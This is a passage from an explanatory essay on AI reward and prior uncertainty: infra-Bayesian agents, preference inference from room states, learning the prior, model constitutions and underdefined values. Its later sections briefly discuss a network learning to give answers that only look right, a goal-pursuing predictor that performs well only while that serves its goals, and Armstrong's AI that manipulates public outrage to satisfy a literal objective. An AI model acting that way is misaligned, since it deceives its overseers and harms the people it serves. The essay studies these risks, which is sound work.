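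Peden and colleagues also measured the losses from using a wide credal set. Simulated players repeatedly observed a coin of unknown bias, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. One player, Stan, used a flat prior. Another used a credal set ranging from a prior strongly favouring heads to one strongly favouring tails. After 8 heads in 9 tosses, Stan's probability of heads was 82%, while the other player's ranged from 8% to 98%. If a bet on heads cost 0.7 and paid 1, Stan would take it. The other player would bet on tails, which is a mistake if the true probability of heads is 90%.

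Across the tests, the player with the credal set did about as well as Stan for moderately biased coins and worse for very biased ones, and Alpha Cut didn't eliminate the difference. These players used an optimistic rule that gives a weight of 3/4 to the best case, because it had outperformed other rules for credal sets in earlier tests. A maximin player would have refused the bet after those 9 tosses. The tests suit a single prior, since every toss is evidence about the bias and Stan's prior soon stops mattering. They show that credal sets can be wasteful where data are plentiful, which supports using them only for questions the data don't settle.

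### Infra-Bayesianism

Sets of priors can also help when none of an agent's hypotheses is true. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Gelb gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts with a flat prior over it. The coin actually produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side. More data never fix this, because every hypothesis the learner considers is wrong.

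Gelb argues that this kind of failure is unavoidable for an agent in the real world, because the world is more complex than any model the agent could run and contains the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing in 2020, allows hypotheses that can be true while describing only part of the world. A hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how the robot's wheels behave on gravel, but only a range for what students will do when they see the robot coming. The agent can also have an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses, averaging across them while planning for the worst case within each.

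Gelb illustrates the advantage with a game run by Omega, a character who is good at predicting people. Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes, and asks a player one of them. The player wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question is unrelated to their answers expects to gain 5 cents. But if Omega picks a question the player will get wrong whenever there is one, the player wins only a quarter of the time and loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian player refuses to play because their credal set covers every way Omega might choose. A Bayesian would also refuse if they suspected Omega of choosing this way, but they would have to include that suspicion in their prior.

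The theory also has its own update rule, designed so that an agent doesn't abandon its plans. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how it works. Each member of the set is a probability distribution μ with a scale factor λ and an added constant *b*, and it values a plan at

λ × (expected reward under μ) + *b*.

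When an observation rules out some possible outcomes, an ordinary Bayesian drops them and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. An infra-Bayesian agent instead adds the average reward it would have earned in those outcomes to *b*.

This fixes the problem with the ticket. Suppose the robot planned to buy the ticket whichever word landed facing up, and it sees "safe". Seeing "safe" had a probability of 1/2, and the probability of heads is now *q*.

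- Buying is worth ½ × 10*q* = 5*q* in the case that happened, plus 5 × (1 − *q*) for the case that didn't. The total is 5 for every *q*.
- Keeping the points is worth ½ × 4 = 2, plus the same 5 × (1 − *q*). The lowest total is 2, when *q* is 1.

The robot buys the ticket, as it planned. (A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking.) The drawback is that the agent's decisions now depend on rewards from events it knows did not happen.

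### What the agents are guaranteed to achieve

The main theoretical results are limits on regret. These papers define regret unusually, as how far the agent's reward falls short of the best it could have guaranteed if it had known the true credal sets from the start. This standard is lower than the best reward available with hindsight, but the agent can meet it in a world it can't fully predict.

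Kosoy studied *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes. For example, a program might set a city's traffic lights each day. The average number of leisure trips from one neighbourhood is constant, but residents switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. For problems with this kind of linear structure, the total regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero. It falls about tenfold when the number of days grows a hundredfold.

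Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the theory to a much wider range of problems, including ones where the agent takes many steps in each episode. With *S* states, *A* actions, *T* episodes and *H* steps per episode, their upper bound on total regret grows roughly as *H*√(*S*³*AT*). An earlier bound grew as *T*^(2/3). If the number of episodes increases a hundredfold, the old bound rises about 22-fold and the new one tenfold. The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can match it is an open question.

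These guarantees require a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one of the agent's partial descriptions is true. If the probability of harmful ice was at most 4% in every description, and the real figure was higher, the guarantees would not apply.

### The first working agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

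In the first experiment, the agent chose between two arms. The probability of a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and both probabilities could change in any way within those ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret could be at most 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first arm.

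Each comparison agent was a Bayesian certain of one particular pair of probabilities, and some of these pairs favoured the first arm. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a flat prior would also have chosen the second arm. So the experiment shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but not that a Bayesian with a sensible prior would do worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent chose the best policy at each level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew all the rules and payoffs, so it had nothing to learn.

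The experiment most relevant to the pond involved a trap. One arm paid 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign any probability to the world being risky and planned for the worst case. The Bayesian agents started with either a 99% or a 1% probability that the world was risky. Greedy agents always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. The others used *Thompson sampling*, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

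| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Prior on a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.5% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.5% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 64.5% | 624 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 8.0% | 38.4 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 580.8 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
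| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The arms differ by 0.4 points per pull in a safe world, so this regret is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times. The agent probably never discovered that the better arm was safe, because the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it gives no information about the trap.

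The experiment did not test priors between 1% and 99%, the range that matters most to a designer. The regret figures imply that the trap had about a 1% chance of going off on each pull, for an average loss of 10 points per pull. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm has the higher reward, it should avoid that arm if it assigns a probability above 4% to being in a risky world, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A Bayesian with a prior of 5% would therefore probably have been about as careful as the infra-Bayesian agent, and would have given up about as much reward in safe worlds.

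### Uncertainty about the reward

Nearly all of this work on agents concerns uncertainty about the environment. The agents in both theoretical papers have a known reward function and calculate their reward from what they observe. The agent in the trap experiment is uncertain about its payoffs, but it observes the loss of 1,000 points when it happens. The delivery robot might get no such signal. If its written reward gives ice a weight of 0, it will record the shortcut as a success even if the ice has ruined the parcels.

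The decision rule is easy to apply to rewards. A robot can have a set of distributions over reward functions and choose the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward. Aryal and colleagues note that existing work on robust planning already allows sets of reward functions, and the Lavaland robot planned with a sampled set. But the designer would still have to limit how bad the robot assumes an unfamiliar terrain can be and choose the reference point for comparing rewards.

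The robot would also need a model of how people's behaviour depends on what they want, and that model could be a set too. Suppose the robot with the range of 1% to 30% believes a person is right about ice somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. If the person tells it to cross, the upper bound stays at 30%, because the person may be guessing, and the robot goes round. A robot that was sure the person was right 90% of the time would have crossed.

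The regret guarantees are harder to transfer because they rely on the agent seeing its rewards, which lets it discover when a hypothesis overestimates them. A robot that learns its reward from people never sees the true reward. At most, it could be guaranteed the best worst-case result over all the rewards consistent with people's behaviour, and those would still include weights of 0 and −10 for ice.

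None of these infra-Bayesian studies infers an unknown reward from human behaviour. Giacomini and Kitagawa's method is the closest match because it handles parameters like the ice weight, but economists use it to estimate things like the effects of oil-market shocks rather than what a person wants.

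## Priors chosen on purpose

Even a designer who gives the robot a set of priors has to choose the set. But designers know many things that aren't in the training data, such as that ice is slippery and that people rarely want their belongings broken. So a natural reply to the problem is that depending on a prior is harmless if the prior is good. Researchers and AI companies have tried several ways to get a good prior.

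### Inferring preferences from a room

Suppose Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact, even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that the robot can learn from the intact vase. People have already arranged the places where they live to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence about what they want.

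The likelihood of a given reward is the probability that the room would look as it does if Alice had been acting on that reward. The robot calculates this by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as it is now, assuming that Alice usually chose the better actions.

For example, suppose there are two equally short routes across the room, one of them through the vase, and the prior probability that Alice minds breaking it is 10%. If she doesn't mind, she picks a route at random. If she does, she avoids the vase 99% of the time.

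- After one crossing, the intact vase raises the probability that she minds from 10% to 18%.
- After ten crossings, it raises it to 99%, because an Alice who didn't mind would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving the vase whole.
- If the vase stands in a corner away from both routes, the probability stays at 10% however often she crosses.

Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds the weights that best explain the room, given a bell-shaped prior over them. The robot then combines these weights with its written reward to plan. They compared this robot with three others in small grids. One used only the written reward, one also avoided any change to the room's features, and one used relative reachability, the side-effect penalty that Krakovna and colleagues designed.

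| Test | Written reward only | Avoid any change | Relative reachability | Inferred from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | fails | works | works | works |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | fails | fails | works | works |
| Pick apples without being told to | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | fails | fails | fails | works |
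| Walk round a vase that Alice never went near | fails | works | works | fails |

The robot that avoided any change broke the train immediately to keep it in one place. In the apple test, the written reward was zero, but another robot saw two apples in a basket that had once been empty and inferred that Alice wanted more. A side-effect penalty can't do this, since it only discourages change.

The last row shows the ice problem again. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, so the vase was equally likely to survive whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When the researchers removed the robot's knowledge of where Alice had started, it considered starting points from which she would have had to pass the vase, and it walked round it. The robot improved because it made a different assumption about Alice's past, without any new evidence about the vase.

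The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve almost any goal. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, if it assumes she picked two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she didn't care much about apples.

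This kind of evidence could help the delivery robot where watching people avoid mud could not. If the pond has been frozen for a week and lies between two busy buildings, but the snow on it has no footprints, people have probably been avoiding the ice. On the first morning of the frost, though, the robot could learn nothing from the untouched snow.

### Larger worlds and conflicting evidence

The original algorithm has to consider every possible history, which is feasible only in a tiny grid. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to infer the past instead. Their program simulates backwards from the observed state to find what the person probably did. It then simulates forwards from that earlier point, using a policy for its current guess at the reward. It raises the weights of features more common in the backward simulation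 and lowers the weights of those more common in the forward one. If its guess is that Alice likes breaking vases, the forward simulation breaks the vase but the backward one can't, so the weight on broken vases falls.

They tested this on simulated bodies such as a two-legged "cheetah". From a single moment of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance and hop forward, though it sometimes fell over. On simpler skills, simulating the past did not always work better. Rewarding the cheetah just for resembling one moment of backward running scored 12,443, close to the 13,361 of the policy that supplied the moment, while simulating the past scored only 5,730. But for keeping a pendulum upright, simulating the past scored 303 out of 1,000, and rewarding resemblance scored 6.

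In all these tests, the observed state came from a policy that was good at the task. Real rooms are less reliable evidence of what people want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, who is too busy to clean his room, so the mess is weak evidence of how clean he would like it to be. They also point out that their model assumes one person, while most environments are shaped by many people who limit what the others can do. With that assumption, a robot that inferred preferences from a city street might conclude that people like traffic jams.

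The robot's inferences from the room can also conflict with what people tell it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods of her request and her past purchases, which works only if both models of Alice are right. If one is wrong, every candidate reward may fit one source very badly, and the posterior can be meaningless.

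When sources disagree, one recommendation is to fall back on a broader distribution that includes the trade-offs between those the sources suggest. Valuing an hour at $1 would favour the $2 flight and valuing it at $2 would favour the $6 one, so the assistant has a reason to ask the user. A broader distribution gives less guidance, however. A method can recover some of it by trusting the sources wherever they agree, but then it has no protection against a mistake they share.

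### Assuming that the unfamiliar is bad

An argument from online discussions of reward uncertainty extends the idea from a room to the whole world. People have spent thousands of years changing their surroundings to suit themselves, and natural selection had already adapted them to those surroundings. The present world is therefore far better for us than a random arrangement of matter, and a large change in a random direction would almost certainly make it worse. If people could have predicted that some very different state would be better, and had been able to reach it, they would probably have reached it already.

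By this argument, a prior should be lopsided. A state unlike anything the AI has observed should have a low expected value, and most of the uncertainty about it should be on the downside, with some probability on outcomes as bad as human extinction.

This prior covers things that an AI would miss if it inferred what people want from the state of a room. Shah and colleagues note that their algorithm would never infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because no person's choices put it there. The evolutionary half of the argument gives an AI a reason to leave the oxygen alone.

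A lopsided prior also changes what an ordinary expected-value planner does. With a symmetric prior centred on zero, the delivery robot expects to gain the full 5 points from crossing the pond. But if its prior for any surface nobody has crossed is a 90% chance of no harm, a 9% chance of losing 20 points and a 1% chance of losing 500, the expected loss is 1.8 + 5 = 6.8. Crossing is then worth −1.8, so the robot goes round. In Lavaland, a symmetric prior gave the robot no way to tell lava from a pot of gold. With a lopsided prior, the robot would act as if the unknown terrain were lava, which will usually be right but means missing the gold when it is there.

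The same argument supports a further correction for the optimizer's curse. A planner that compares a million independent plans should rank each plan by its average value minus about five standard deviations, which favours plans the planner understands well.

Rohin Shah liked the idea of a prior based on the world being adapted to people, which he said had motivated his own work on inferring preferences from the state of the world. He was less convinced by the rest. A correction for the optimizer's curse changes the decision only if it differs between actions, and he didn't see where the differences would come from. He also thought uncertainty about the reward should already lead an agent to ask questions, so explicit risk aversion should be unnecessary in principle, though it might be a useful safety margin. His main objection was that even if researchers knew how an agent ought to reason,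 they wouldn't know how to make a neural network reason that way.

The argument also has a weakness in its first step. Random changes would nearly always be harmful, but people and planners don't propose changes at random. Anaesthesia and vaccination were unprecedented, and a prior that penalizes novelty would have counted against them until someone tested them. The designer also has to decide which states count as unfamiliar, just as Plaut and colleagues' agent needed a suitable measure of similarity.

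An agent may never have been shown how to test a situation before acting. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent facing two doors. Opening one wins gold worth 10 points, and opening the other loses 100 points to a tiger. The expert demonstrator knows where the tiger is, so it always opens the door to the gold without listening first. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen at the doors before choosing. If listening always reveals the tiger and takes away 1 point, the agent can expect 9 points, ignoring discounting. If it instead copies the expert's pattern of choosing each door half the time, it averages −45.

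No demonstration includes listening, so the data can't determine the penalty for it. Vuorio and colleagues have the designer supply a prior for that penalty. This works well if the designer realizes that the penalty is small. But if a general rule subtracted 60 points for any action nobody had demonstrated, listening would be worth −50, and the agent would do better to open a door at random. A prior that penalizes new actions needs an exception for safe ways of gathering information, such as drilling a small hole in the ice from the bank.

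The argument's author accepted that an agent with this prior and too little experience might do nothing at all, or ask people to switch it off because it was too dangerous to exist. The author considered this failure safe as long as developers responded by giving the next version more experience, not a less cautious prior. The robotaxi incidents suggest that developers whose machines keep stopping will be under pressure to make the prior less cautious instead.

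### Learning the prior people would endorse

A different approach starts from Shah's practical objection. A neural network already has something like a prior, including a bias towards simple functions, but nobody chose it for being sensible. Paul Christiano (2020) observes in *Learning the prior* that the results are nowhere near what a thoughtful person would believe after seeing the same data.

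Christiano considers this a safety problem as well as a waste of data. A network trained on questions whose answers people can check might learn to give whatever answer looks right to them. Doing so can be simpler than working out the truth, and the difference would appear only on questions whose answers people can't check. He also worries that the simplest accurate predictor may be a program that pursues its own goals and uses a better prior than the network's. Such a program might predict well only as long as that served its goals.

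He proposes using people's judgement, instead of the network's bias, to decide how the lessons of the training data apply to new cases. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* explains this with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow. In the new, unlabelled photos, some huskies are on grass. A network could easily learn that a white lower half means "husky", which fits the labelled photos perfectly. The people available know what dogs are but can't name the breeds.

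1. People judge how plausible various written instructions for labelling dogs are, before seeing the data. A model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People look at single photos and judge how likely each label would be if a given set of instructions were true. Another model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A computer searches for the instructions *z* with the highest score, which is log prior(*z*) plus the sum of log P(label | photo, *z*) over all the labelled photos.
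4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photos.
5. A network learns from those labels and labels the rest of the new photos.

Suppose the search compares "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" with "a husky is any picture with a white lower half". Both predict the labels equally well, so the sums in step 3 are equal, and a million more photos of huskies on snow would not separate them. If people give the first description a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in a million, the first ends up 10,000 times as probable as the second. The prior still decides between them, but now people have chosen it. The final network never has to extrapolate from snow to grass, because it learns from a random sample of the photos it will label.

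Barnes calls this more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and it faces serious difficulties. Searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient to follow. Some knowledge may also not fit into words. It is unclear, for example, how instructions could convey what a network has learned about protein folding.

An alternative is to make *z* a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then use a part labelled "pointy ears" without knowing how it works. But the notes could be wrong, since labelling the snow detector "husky detector" would fit the training photos just as well. The hope is that people would find the structure implausible once they saw that snow could trigger the husky label without ears or fur.

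The size of *z* is also a problem. To compete with ordinary training, *z* must hold roughly everything a network could learn from the data, and Christiano later came to expect that it would be about as large as the network itself. A person could look up the few parts of *z* relevant to one photo, but step 3 depends on judging whether the whole of *z* is plausible, which is much harder.

The procedure also doesn't rule out rare disasters. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a model trained on *N* answers and then used for 10*N* more could have a 1 in 10*N* chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. It would probably pass training and still cause a catastrophe in use. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that something else would have to deal with rare failures. He still considered it progress, because developers would at least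 know which behaviour was good.

Step 4 is the hardest requirement to meet for situations nobody foresaw, because it needs a sample of the new cases. Someone has to photograph huskies on grass before the network can learn from people's answers about them. The delivery robot's designers had no pictures of the frozen pond. They could keep *z* and consult people when the frost came, but until then the robot's behaviour on ice would depend on how its networks extended those people's judgements.

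### Writing values down with reasons

AI companies have adopted a simpler version of the idea by writing down the values they want and explaining them. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to show good judgement in novel situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic (2026) writes in the constitution that judgement can adapt to new situations in ways fixed rules cannot, but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. It therefore prefers clear rules where mistakes would have severe consequences or individual judgement may not be robust enough.

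OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's equivalent document, as a formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI's stated reason is that AI systems need a clear public framework as they become more capable and more widely used.

Reasons can partly serve as a prior because they limit how a rule extends to new situations. If the delivery robot is told only to "avoid mud", its instructions don't settle how it should treat ice. If it is told to "avoid mud, because the wheels may skid and damage the parcels", and it understands the reason, it will be careful on ice as well. "Avoid mud, because it dirties the wheels" would not have this effect. A designer can give the right reason without having thought of ice, which is an advantage over a list of weights.

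But how a network interprets the reasons depends on what it learned before. Reward models built on different pretrained networks kept different preferences after training on the same human judgements, and networks trained on the same document could differ in a similar way. Thin ice tests this because the danger there is falling through, which the sentence about skidding doesn't mention. The robot will recognize that danger only if it generalizes from "damage the parcels".

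Anthropic's document includes a safeguard against such errors. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, when aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its own ethical judgement, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This resembles Carey's case for an off switch that doesn't depend on the rest of the system being right. But the safeguard still depends on training having instilled that priority and on Claude applying it in unfamiliar situations.

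Published tests give only limited evidence on that point. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI tested an earlier version of the Model Spec with AI-written, expert-reviewed prompts covering routine and complex cases, and with a pilot study of more than 1,000 users. Early results showed that models were following the document better than before. This is weaker evidence about cases the instructions don't cover, which call for judgement, than about cases where the experts could tell what the document required.

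Developers could learn more by training several models on the same document from different random starts and comparing their choices in situations the document doesn't mention. Eisenstein and colleagues found large disagreements between reward models this way, without needing to know which was right. Agreement would be less informative, since the models could share a mistake.

### Questions people have not settled

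Grading a model's answer in an unfamiliar case requires a right answer, and there may not be one. Stuart Armstrong, whose work on concept extrapolation produced the CoinRun agent that went back for the coin, gives an example in *Beyond the human training distribution*. An AI runs a company and is supposed to create value for its shareholders. It starts making partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the AI planned, the public is outraged, the government bans further production, and the company closes, leaving the shareholders with the only such bears in existence, which bring them prestige and are excellent companions.

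Someone could settle part of this by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners and comparing that with the lost value of the shares. That wouldn't settle whether it was right to make the bears. Most people have never considered that question, and Armstrong expects them to want more information and time. They will look for comparisons, perhaps with keeping pets or servants, and their conclusion may depend on which comparison occurs to them first or how they heard the story.

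He calls human values in such cases underdefined, but not undefined. People can usually rule out absurd answers, such as raising a company's value by hacking the display that shows its share price. He thinks their choice among the remaining answers is partly accidental. The forum comment *It is not that human values are particularly stable* makes the related point that, because people rationalize, it is never fully clear what their true values were.

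Such cases can have high stakes, as in Armstrong's example of the secession of the southern American states in 1860 and 1861. The constitution seemed to forbid secession but didn't specify whether a president could use force to stop it. James Buchanan concluded that the federal government had no such power, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers and fought. Both could point to precedents. Even with unlimited data on American political values up to 1860, someone might not have been able to tell which answer those values implied.

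This limits what any method can recover by learning a prior from people. A husky on grass is still a husky, so the instructions can be right or wrong about it. But suppose 70% of people approve of the teddy bears when an interviewer mentions pets first, and 40% when the interviewer mentions servants first. A network trained on either set of interviews would reproduce the answers accurately, but its values would depend on which the interviewer mentioned first. More interviews of the same kind would make the result look more certain without removing that dependence.

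Armstrong thinks an AI must learn to extend values roughly as people do, because a very capable one will constantly meet possibilities that people have never considered. Even if it learns this, it would be choosing one of several extensions that people might have accepted. The delivery robot's designers can find out whether the ice is thick enough by drilling a hole, but although researchers could find out whether the teddy bears suffer, people would still have to decide what they think of making them.
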